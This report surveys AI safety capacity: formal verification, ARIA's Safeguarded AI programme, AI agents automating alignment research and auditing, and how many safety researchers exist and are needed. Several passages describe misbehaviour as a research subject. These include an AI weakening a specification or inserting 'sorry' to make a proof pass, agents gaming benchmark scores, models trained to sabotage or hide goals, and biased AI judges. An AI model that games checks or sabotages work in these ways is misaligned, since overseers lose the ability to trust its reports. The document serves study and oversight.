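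The main objection is that nobody can write the specification or the world model for an AI system that does many different things. An assistant that talks to millions of people can do harm by giving bad medical advice, manipulating people, or helping with a crime. A specification would have to define each of these harms precisely, and the world model would have to predict how people react to what they read.

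*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model need not be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. Where the truth is uncertain, the model can cautiously allow for more outcomes than could really happen.

This reply works well for the reactor, where engineers know the equations and can bound their uncertainty, but much less well for the assistant. A cautious model of people would have to allow for almost any reaction, including dangerous ones, to almost any message, so the verifier would approve hardly anything. With a narrower model it would approve more, but somebody would have to show that the model leaves out nothing important about people. For open-ended behaviour, the proposal replaces checking the AI with checking the world model, which may be just as hard.

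The largest practical test of the idea has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. It began in 2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple with a budget of £59 million. The programme's updated thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, describes the original aim as showing that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical work. The programme had three technical areas, which were building tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs (Technical Area 1), machine learning (Technical Area 2) and applications (Technical Area 3).

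In June 2025 the programme was still planning a major investment in machine learning. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a call that offered £18 million for a single team to lead the second phase of Technical Area 2. By the end of the year, ARIA had shifted its efforts from that area to a more ambitious version of the tools. Dalrymple later became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann is now programme director. The programme now focuses on tools for mathematical assurance and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA still has an open call for new projects, with quarterly reviews, but expects to fund only a few.

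On its *Safeguarded AI* website, ARIA attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. That is plausible, since a public agency has less reason to pay for its own machine learning if commercial models can already do much of the work. The change doesn't prove that world models failed, and one group in the programme is still working with industrial partners to produce medicines more reliably. But the programme has moved towards cybersecurity, which is mostly about software. Formal verification already had its best results there, and specifications are much easier to write for software than for human welfare.

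### When an AI writes the proof

Writing proofs is unusually well suited to automation because a proof assistant checks an AI's proof the same way it checks a person's, so nobody has to trust the AI or even read the proof. In 2025, AI systems wrote Lean proofs for most of the problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students.

For the seL4 kernel, the two specifications took seven person-months and the proofs specific to the kernel took 11 person-years. An AI that could write all of those proofs would remove most of the work. Contest results don't show how close AI is to doing this, because each contest problem is separate, while a kernel proof has to keep more than 150 linked invariants consistent.

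AI has also begun to write the verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, with 2,278.6 points against the winner's 2,344.0. The same two people were on the team for nnenum, an older tool from the same university, which came eleventh with 489.3 points.

Some of that gap comes from hardware, since Vibecheck used a graphics processor and nnenum did not. Vibecheck could also draw on years of published methods, and one of the two people, Stanley Bak, has helped organise the competition for years. The result therefore shows how much AI can speed up an expert, but gives little evidence of what a beginner could do with the same assistant.

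An AI-written verifier also needs more scrutiny than an AI-written formal proof, because people only have to trust the small program that checks the proof. Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers from Vibecheck, but they don't know the right answer to most problems in advance. On those problems, they can catch a false claim of safety only if another tool finds a counterexample, so they would not notice if every tool missed it.

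People still have to choose the property and check the specification, especially since *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found mistranslations. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not guarantee that the specification describes what users expect.

People also have to stay involved after they write the specification, because it can change during the proof. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. Roughly half corrected bugs, and the others made the proof easier. An AI with permission to make such changes could make the proof easier by weakening the specification. In the payment example, it could change the limit from 100 to 1,000, or prove the theorem only for requests already below 100. It could also use the "sorry" command, which makes Lean accept an unfinished proof with a warning. A program can search for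 "sorry", but a person has to judge whether a new limit is acceptable.

Simple examples help reviewers find gaps in a specification. Anyone who asks what cap(60) should be will notice that the original specification permits 0. For seL4, a reviewer would have to read 4,900 lines of abstract specification instead of 200,000 lines of proof, but would need to know enough about both logic and operating systems to notice what was missing.

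## How far AI systems can do the experts' work

A company can accept an AI-written proof because a proof assistant checks it. Most safety research has no such checker, so each stage needs its own argument for handing the work to AI. In a typical project, someone chooses a question, designs an experiment, runs it, interprets the outcome and judges whether the result is good enough to rely on. AI agents could do this work. They are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by writing code, running programs and searching the web.

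In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on most of these stages at once. They took one research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use and separate credit for chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

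The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But when they gave the question about tables to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using different agent software, the model failed in nearly all the same ways.

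### Choosing a question and designing the experiment

People chose the questions in that study, so the agents only had to choose hypotheses. The agents did this well, and the graders noticed that the hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

Research ideas from a language model can look better as proposals than they prove when carried out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. The AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.98 points between proposal and finished project, and the human ideas' score fell by 0.63, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). On effectiveness, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas as proposals (6.00 against 4.83) but lower as finished projects (4.13 against 4.78). The final difference isn't statistically significant when each idea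 counts once, so the AI ideas lost their lead but didn't clearly turn out worse. Newer models may do better.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong in designing their experiments. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small datasets, often handpicked or artificial, and dropped the hypotheses when the tests failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that the detector it was supposed to build couldn't exist.

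Agents do much better when a score tells them whether a design works. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a strong model learns from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher).

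Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five more days, about 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 for roughly $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. That was a single trial with a simple scoring method, but Anthropic also observed that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

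Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a job closer to everyday safety work. They picked ten faults: agreeing with users' false beliefs, obeying disguised harmful requests, following instructions hidden in data, seeking power, deceiving, making unsupported claims, social bias, violating privacy, gaming a stated goal, and concealing uncertainty. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, a monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and the method then had about 30 minutes on one chip to retrain a small model. Three to five benchmarks measured the result. For each benchmark b,

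closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

which is 0 if nothing improved and 1 if the model became perfect. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. For all ten faults, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for the same benchmarks. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%.

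Chen and colleagues decline to call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it scored, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours lucky results, and there were only about four human ideas per fault. With the same number of attempts, the researchers might have caught up.

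The agents were cheap. Each cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five of them could work for 48 hours for about $960, not counting the chips. One researcher, at $150 an hour, cost $1,200 for eight hours.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and found no clear difference. This suggests that agents don't need a researcher's guidance once the goal is fixed. But people had already decided which faults mattered and which benchmarks measured them.

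### Running it

Kirgis and colleagues' agents ran the experiments with little trouble. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, used hundreds of hours of chip time and compiled finished papers. During the runs, people intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

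### Interpreting the evidence

An audit depends heavily on interpretation. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) introduced three agents for this work, including an investigator that could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search training data. In an auditing game where three of four human teams had found a model's hidden goal, the investigator succeeded in only 13% of attempts and tended to get stuck on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, success rose to 42%. Even that figure may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop it.

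The evaluation agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it, and most failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for faults nobody has named. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to find them among many suspicious transcripts.

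Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) made a similar tool freely available. A researcher describes a scenario, an auditor model acts it out with the target model, and a judge model scores the conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user. Anthropic's pilot ran 111 scenarios with 14 target models and five auditors, for a total of 7,770 conversations. One evaluation that had taken more than an afternoon to build took about 15 minutes to recreate with Petri, although by then the researchers knew what they wanted. People still have to supply the scenarios, because the models were poor at inventing realistic ones.

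The evidence on reading a model's internals is weaker. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes an agent that explained the roles of a model's components about as well as experts on six published tasks. But the agent may have remembered or guessed the published answers, and the experts' explanations could be subjective or incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The investigator then found hidden opposition to AI regulation in 88% of runs on one type of model, up from 0%. Across all behaviours, though, black-box tools did better. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of the field, concludes that activation oracles have not yet given agents clear gains.

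### Judging the result

Kirgis and colleagues let their agents send drafts to AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. But it listed them alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. It is also unclear whether the reviewer could recognise good work, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about these two papers.

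A person working with an agent can do better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person and an auditing agent examined five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three saboteurs and cleared the other two models. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide its sabotage, so the task was much easier than finding a concealed aim.

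### Whether fewer experts would be enough

The argument for substituting AI agents for experts is that experts are scarce and spend much of their time building tests, running them and reading transcripts. Agents can do a lot of this work for a few dollars an hour, and hundreds can work at once. Unlike human teams, they can also replay an auditing game any number of times. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might even make up for poor judgement about which ones to try.

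People still have to check the work that AI systems produce. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes groups of agents that produced, within a few weeks, notes, drafts, proofs and code that would take the researchers an estimated several months to review. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) explains that checking is slow because a reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning behind a result before judging it, whereas a person who did the work would have worked out that reasoning along the way.

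A small calculation shows how much this matters. Assume that a project takes an expert 100 hours alone, that agents can do 80 of those hours, and that the expert needs 20 hours to review the result. Each project then takes 40 expert hours, so output per expert rises by a factor of 100/40, or 2.5. All the inputs in this table are assumed:

| Hours agents take over | Hours of review | Expert hours per project | Output per expert |
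|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 5 times |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 95 | 20 | 25 | 4 times |
| 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 times |

Review becomes the limit, because output can't rise more than fivefold while each result needs 20 hours of checking, however good the agents get. If only half the results pass review, each usable one takes 80 expert hours, and the 2.5-fold increase in output falls to 1.25-fold, assuming the expert's own projects always succeed.

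The 20 hours of review are a quarter of the 80 hours saved, which may be too low an estimate. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output. Skipping the review would also double the output from 2.5 to 5, which is an obvious temptation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as automation gets cheaper and expert checking gets more expensive, economic pressure will push people to use unverified work.

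Experts may not need to review everything. Chen and colleagues could use benchmarks to rank about 150 methods per fault and then study the top-ranked one. Their agents also had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing its score, which makes review easier and prevents them from inventing a rationale afterwards. This works if the score measures the right thing. No such score exists for questions like those in the Kirgis study, so a person has to read the paper.

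AI could also do the checking, but the checker may share the faults it is looking for. Suppose two reviewers each miss a serious flaw one time in ten. Both will miss it one time in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they have the same blind spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, 2026) argues that shared weights, data and training make shared blind spots more likely among AI systems than among people. The argument applies even if the agents aren't sabotaging anything, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. Ten papers that all seem to show a model is safe may also depend on one mistaken assumption, so counting them as independent evidence in a safety case would lead to far too much confidence.

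Some evidence suggests that AI judges are biased. In the Petri pilot, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than other judges did. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to monitor agents built on the same model for cheating. The monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor may have missed some cases.

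Developers can reduce the risk by using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did in the pilot, and by planting known faults to see which ones a checker misses. However, models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and planted faults may not resemble natural ones. People share blind spots too, so it is fair to compare AI review with human review as it is actually done. Bowkis and colleagues see two longer-term possibilities, both of which they regard as unsolved: breaking hard judgements into parts that people can check, and training agents on checkable tasks in the hope that the skill carries over to tasks that are hard to check.

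Automation also speeds up the development of the systems that need checking. Capability research has quick, measurable feedback, while some safety failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) adds that once most of AI development is automated, the remaining human steps limit its speed, so each further step handed to agents speeds it up more than the last. Human review is one of those steps, and the pressure to drop it grows as the rest of development gets faster.

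The best reply is that safety work can speed up too. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score on Petri to 65% in about 60 hours, using some 2,400 examples. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but it covers only the ten chosen faults, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that measured its success. Benchmarks also need replacing as models become too capable for them.

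Even if agents make each expert much more productive, the field could need more experts. If output per expert rose to 2.5 times its current level while the amount of work to check tripled, the field would need 20% more experts.

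## How many people do this work, and how many are needed

According to the most detailed public count, from September 2025, about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety and another 500 or so worked on policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, or the same amount of part-time work.

The count comes from searching for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visiting their websites, and estimating how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 organisations and 645 FTEs, of which 620 were at organisations still active in 2025. A curve fitted to the years since 2010 rises by 21% a year, doubling about every 3.6 years. If that trend has held, the 620 FTEs had grown to about 750 by September 2026.

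The growth rate is less certain than the curve suggests. A 2022 count by the same person found about 300 technical FTEs, and the curve fitted to it predicted 484 for 2025. The field may have outgrown that prediction, or the second search may have found groups that the first one missed. The published list also has only one headcount per organisation, along with its founding year. If the curve comes from that list, it shows when organisations were founded, not how fast they hired.

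Each organisation on the list has a single label. Adding up the entries under three of the labels gives a rough idea of how many people do each kind of checking:

| Label | Organisations | Technical FTEs | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic, 40 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | UK AISI, 50 |
| Provably safe AI | 1 | 1 | ARIA, 1 |

The figure of 122 could be too high or too low. It includes all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs, although the company's safety researchers do many things besides interpretability. It leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which is among 30 FTEs labeled "miscellaneous".

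The figure for provably safe AI, one FTE, is even less useful. That FTE is at ARIA, which funds other groups to do the research, and the list omits the teams behind the seL4 kernel and the verifier α,β-CROWN. So the figure reflects how few people do formal verification at organisations known for AI safety, but many more people have the skill.

Other faults are mistakes or omissions. Apart Research, a non-profit, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. The table lists 50 for UK AISI, which now reports more than 100 technical staff. It lists 10 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center replied that it had about 18. The member also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing and that many academics work on safety without calling it that. The compiler agreed that the count really measures how many people work at AI safety organisations.

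Removing the duplicate subtracts 10 or 40 people, and updating the UK AISI figure adds at least 50, so those two errors roughly cancel. Nothing offsets the missing academics, so 620 is probably too low. The non-technical figure may be too high because it includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of that work concerns the governance of very advanced AI.

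### Engineers who could switch

A field of several hundred people could grow quickly by borrowing engineers from elsewhere. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many suitable people work at IT consultancies, which do technical work for other companies. The researchers screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine learning services. Their central estimate is that 1,121 of the roughly 3.27 million employees at these firms, or about one in 2,900, could do demanding machine learning research, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165.

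To qualify, a person had to be able to train a language model from scratch, implement a method from a written description, and find out why a model was misbehaving. They also had to follow research papers and explain their own work clearly. This is a high standard for an engineer, but it doesn't require experience in AI safety.

Two reviewers read 585 LinkedIn profiles and accepted 153 as experts. The team then tested three keyword searches and three language models as cheaper substitutes, comparing their results with the reviewers' judgements. Combined, the six methods accepted 79% of the profiles the reviewers had accepted and rejected 92.6% of the others.

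Those rates sound good, but experts are so rare in these firms that most of the people accepted could still be wrong. If a share p of a firm's employees are experts, the chance that an accepted employee really is one is

0.79p / (0.79p + 0.074(1 − p)).

For firms with fewer than 100 employees, the team assumed in advance that an average of 10% of employees were experts, which makes the chance 54%. For firms with more than 10,000, they assumed 0.1%, which makes the chance about 1%. Their full model also takes into account which of the six methods agreed with one another, but it starts from the same assumed shares, so the total depends heavily on them.

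The largest firms also have the weakest data. The team used language models to read about 250,000 profiles, under a tenth of the workforce, because it couldn't get or afford the rest. For most of the biggest consultancies, it had only counts of keyword matches. It generated artificial employee records from these counts, then halved the results to align them with firms that had both kinds of data. The 20 firms with over 10,000 employees account for 401 of the 1,121 experts, with an interval of 57 to 1,474.

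Schons and colleagues also tried the method on companies whose staff are well known. It found nine machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which is far too few. They blame the starting assumptions, which were chosen for consultancies, and the lack of language-model ratings for Anthropic. The assumptions shouldn't affect the consultancy results much, but ratings are also missing for the large consultancies. Their main estimate is best read as between a few hundred and a few thousand.

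The experts are concentrated in a minority of firms. The method found none at 126 of the 403 firms, and 890 of the 1,121 experts at 81 firms. Somebody looking for help could start with those 81.

The study also tested whether firms could do the work. The team approached 97 companies, 57 of them from outside the group of 403, and offered them a chance at a two-month alignment project. Twenty applied, and eight advanced to a paid trial. Each had three days and the equivalent of two full-time people to add a new unlearning method to an existing research codebase. Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, and this method removed it one portion at a time.

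Two machine learning researchers scored the results for correctness, experimental rigour, code quality and communication. Three firms scored over 90% and received a recommendation, two passed with conditions, and three failed. The firms' prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, and two worked for free.

Five of the eight passed, which is encouraging, but most of the companies approached had already been screened out. No academics or developers' staff did the same task for comparison, but AI agents did. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made eight attempts each, and every attempt scored between 30% and 40%. Most of the agents wrote a reasonable version of the method, but few ran it to completion and none carried out the final evaluation.

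The agents that failed were models from mid-2025, so that result is already out of date. The Claude Opus 4.8 agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested a year later ran days of experiments with little trouble, but still fell short in choosing and judging experiments. The consultancies had a milder form of the same problem. Even very competent firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to decide what the project should achieve and direct it.

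### What governments would need

Estimates of how many people are needed are harder to find than counts of those already doing the work. One of the most detailed comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants more money for CAISI. IFP estimated the staff needed for each job that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives CAISI, then added computing and other costs. It estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year and a limited one $26 million. CAISI currently has about $15 million.

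The limited version could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. It could also write baseline standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. The equipped version could test more often and more widely, work with the intelligence agencies to study AI projects abroad, and help set up a centre where banks, utilities and others report AI-enabled attacks.

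IFP uses a cost of about $350,000 per person, which is a $195,200 salary multiplied by 1.8 for benefits and other running costs. Dividing its figures for the equipped version by that amount gives an idea of the staff behind them, assuming that these costs are all for staff:

| Task | Cost per year | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
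| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | 29 |

These tasks cost $52 million in total. The rest of the $84 million pays for leaders and support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for overheads, and then 10% of the new total for contracts and 8% for computing. For N people, the whole budget is therefore

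$350,000 × N × 1.10 × 1.18 = $454,300 × N.

Setting this equal to $84 million gives 185 people, and $26 million gives 57. The task figures give a slightly lower total for the equipped version. They imply 149 people before support staff, or 163 to 173 with them, since IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff. An equipped CAISI would therefore employ about 160 to 185 people.

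A salary of $195,200 is low for a senior AI researcher, and IFP acknowledges that the flat rate understates the cost of senior technical staff and overstates the cost of administrators. If the average person cost $450,000, the same $84 million would pay for 144 people. The flat rate is about $194 an hour for an 1,800-hour year, in the middle of the range the consultancies charged in their trial.

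IFP asked people at leading evaluation organisations how many staff the tasks would take, and compared the answers with the size of peers such as UK AISI. A more basic weakness of this method is that the size of those organisations depends partly on what their funders would pay, so it doesn't show how many people the work needs. Other comparisons give very different answers. For example, IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on AI testing if it devoted the same fraction of its government budget to this as the United Kingdom does. At $454,300 per person, that would pay for about 1,870 people, three times the entire technical count for 2025.

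IFP describes its staffing for research on backdoors and adversarial robustness as conservative. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and adversarial robustness is resistance to deliberate attacks. Both are open research problems, so a team could grow much larger before extra people stopped being useful. The total is also lower because IFP expects evaluations to run for many years without major updates, which would let engineers move on to other work once the first set is complete. That seems optimistic, because tests keep becoming outdated as models improve.

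The most commonly cited staffing figure in Europe is 160. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least that many staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose AI models, but doesn't explain how Pour Demain reached the number. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wrote in the European Business Review in December 2024 that he wanted more than 200 people to implement the rules. He complained that a single country had five times the EU's capacity for AI oversight without having a law to implement.

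Only a little over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff belong to its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. If that unit does most of the supervising, reaching the target of 160 by 2030 would require growth of about 41% a year from 2026, twice the rate at which the technical field has grown.

The European and American targets also overlap, and together they come to about 345 people, more than half of the 620 in the technical count. Not all of these people would be researchers, and some are already in their jobs. But governments that hire from the same small group mostly move specialists around without adding to their number. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found at least two members of the EU AI Office who had moved to UK AISI within a year.

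### Staff for auditing every release

Neither target starts from the number of models that somebody has to check. A simple formula does:

N = (D × R × W) / Y.

D is the number of developers, R is how many releases each of them makes per year that need an audit, W is the number of person-weeks per audit, and Y is the number of weeks one auditor works in a year. As an illustration, suppose six developers each make four releases a year, an audit takes 40 person-weeks, and an auditor works 44 weeks. That requires 960 person-weeks, or 22 auditors. All the inputs in this table are assumptions:

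| Developers | Releases each per year | Person-weeks per audit | Auditors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 40 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 | 40 | 44 |
| 15 | 4 | 40 | 55 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 6 | 4 | 200 | 109 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 8 | 200 | 545 |

Estimates of how many auditors are needed range from one person to most of the technical field, though none of the inputs in the table is absurd. Whoever decides which developers and releases need an audit therefore also decides how many auditors are needed.

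The length of an audit is the hardest input to estimate because it depends on the methods. Running existing tests and reading the transcripts might take ten person-weeks. Tracing a hundred short prompts, at three hours each, takes another seven and a half. Proving 1,000 lines of containment software correct would take about 30, at the rate the seL4 team estimated for a second kernel. An audit that did all of this would need close to 50 person-weeks, not counting the work of training a transcoder for the new model.

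AI agents could reduce W. If they made each expert 2.5 times as productive, as in the earlier illustration, the 22 auditors in the first row would fall to nine. This reduction wouldn't apply to an audit that consisted mostly of reviewing the agents' work.

The formula also gives a yearly average, but releases don't arrive evenly. Forty person-weeks of work in the four weeks before a release requires ten people at once. If three developers release models in the same month, the auditors need 30 people, more than the average of 22, and some of them will have little to do in quieter months. With two weeks of access instead of four, they would need 60.

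More importantly, the formula leaves out the people who build the tests. IFP's costing has 70 people developing evaluations and standards and 39 monitoring AI and running tests. Adding a fixed number of developers F gives

N = F + (D × R × W) / Y.

If F is 70, the total in the first row of the table rises from 22 people to 92. Doubling the number of releases then raises it by less than a quarter, to 114. Duplicated work adds far more people. Three auditing organisations that each developed a full set of tests would need 210 developers between them, and sharing one set would free 140 of those people for other work. But the organisations would then all miss the same problems, and a model that had learned to recognise the tests would recognise them whichever auditor ran them.

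### Whether more people would help

Schons and colleagues say at the start of their study that technical talent is the bottleneck for safety and alignment work. The counts partly support this, since a few government offices could employ half the people in the field. But the trial with the consultancies suggests that engineers are easier to find than people who can tell them what to build. Without that direction, engineers who could run almost any experiment might not know which ones are worth running. If one senior researcher can direct five engineers, putting all 1,121 consultants to work would take 224 senior researchers. That is more than a third of the 620 people in the count, and most of those who qualify presumably have their own projects.

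Access to models also limits what additional people can do. In the September 2025 count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have a combined 90 technical FTEs, about one in seven of the total, though the figures for individual companies are guesses. Most of the people on the list work at organizations that can't inspect the internals of an unreleased frontier model whenever they want, although some outside groups test models before release. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, another hundred people with only black-box access would probably have done no better.

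*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on whether people or ideas are scarcer. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them from 1 to 5; 53 did. Respondents rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They rated its tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplies the two average ratings to get a "promise" score.

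The tractability question is close to asking whether more staff would help. At IFP's $350,000 per person, $10 million pays for 14 people for two years. The experts' answers differ a great deal by area:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
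| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 | 3–4 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4 |

Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows even when its ordinary answers leave that out. It bears directly on whether a model hides its intentions. The eight experts who rated it thought it important but were lukewarm about what $10 million would achieve. They were more hopeful about evaluations and about checking which existing interpretability methods can be trusted. The survey included formal verification among its 105 areas but did not list it among the 15 most promising. Its ratings may have been low, or too few people may have rated it, since the survey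 left out 29 areas for that reason.

The samples are very small. The area with the most raters had 16, and three of the areas in the table had four or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. Respondents also rated only areas in which they had expertise, so people who build evaluations were largely judging the value of building evaluations. This makes it less impressive that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. Low tractability scores are harder to dismiss, because specialists had reason to rate their own areas highly.

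A low score can reflect a shortage of money and staff rather than a lack of ideas. O'Brien and colleagues think that security engineering and deep understanding of models both need larger, multi-year programmes. Access control plausibly lacks money and staff, because engineers already know a lot about protecting computer systems. For understanding how models reason, the gaps in circuit tracing suggest that methods are missing. More researchers might find them, but nobody knows how many it would take.

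The survey supports hiring more people to work on evaluations, though perhaps not at every level. Of the 31 respondents who prioritised dangerous capabilities and related areas, five volunteered that the main obstacle was a lack of funding for top talent. Another respondent, writing about efforts to forecast new capabilities, wanted funding to give independent and academic researchers access to the most advanced models. These few comments concern senior people and access, and acting on them would not require a larger pool of junior staff.

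Even in evaluation, extra staff may not speed up all of the work. One respondent thought researchers could probably detect hidden capabilities that they already suspected, but would find unexpected ones much harder to detect. Twice as many testers can check twice as many suspicions, but someone still has to work out which capabilities to look for.

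## How researchers are trained

Most newcomers to AI safety research learn it through short courses and fellowships run by non-profits. A typical newcomer takes an introductory course, learns to train and examine models at a bootcamp, spends several months on a project with an experienced researcher, and then looks for a job. Some skip a stage, and others do a doctorate along the way.

BlueDot Impact runs some of the best-known introductory courses. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports that several employers thought one of its courses or a fellowship could be enough preparation for people with talent or one to three years of relevant experience. They excluded technical research jobs, which require much more practice.

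### Bootcamps

ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, provides some of that practice. Participants build and train small neural networks in an optional first week. They spend a week on interpretability, including linear probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, and another on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Then they learn to build evaluations, and finish with a project of their own.

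Demand has grown much faster than the number of places, as figures from ARENA and its January 2026 course show. The last row is for MATS, a longer research fellowship:

| Programme | Length | Applications | Participants | Participants per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA, September 2025 | 5 weeks | about 280 | 27 | 10 |
| ARENA, January 2026 | 5 weeks | about 370 | 29 | 8 |
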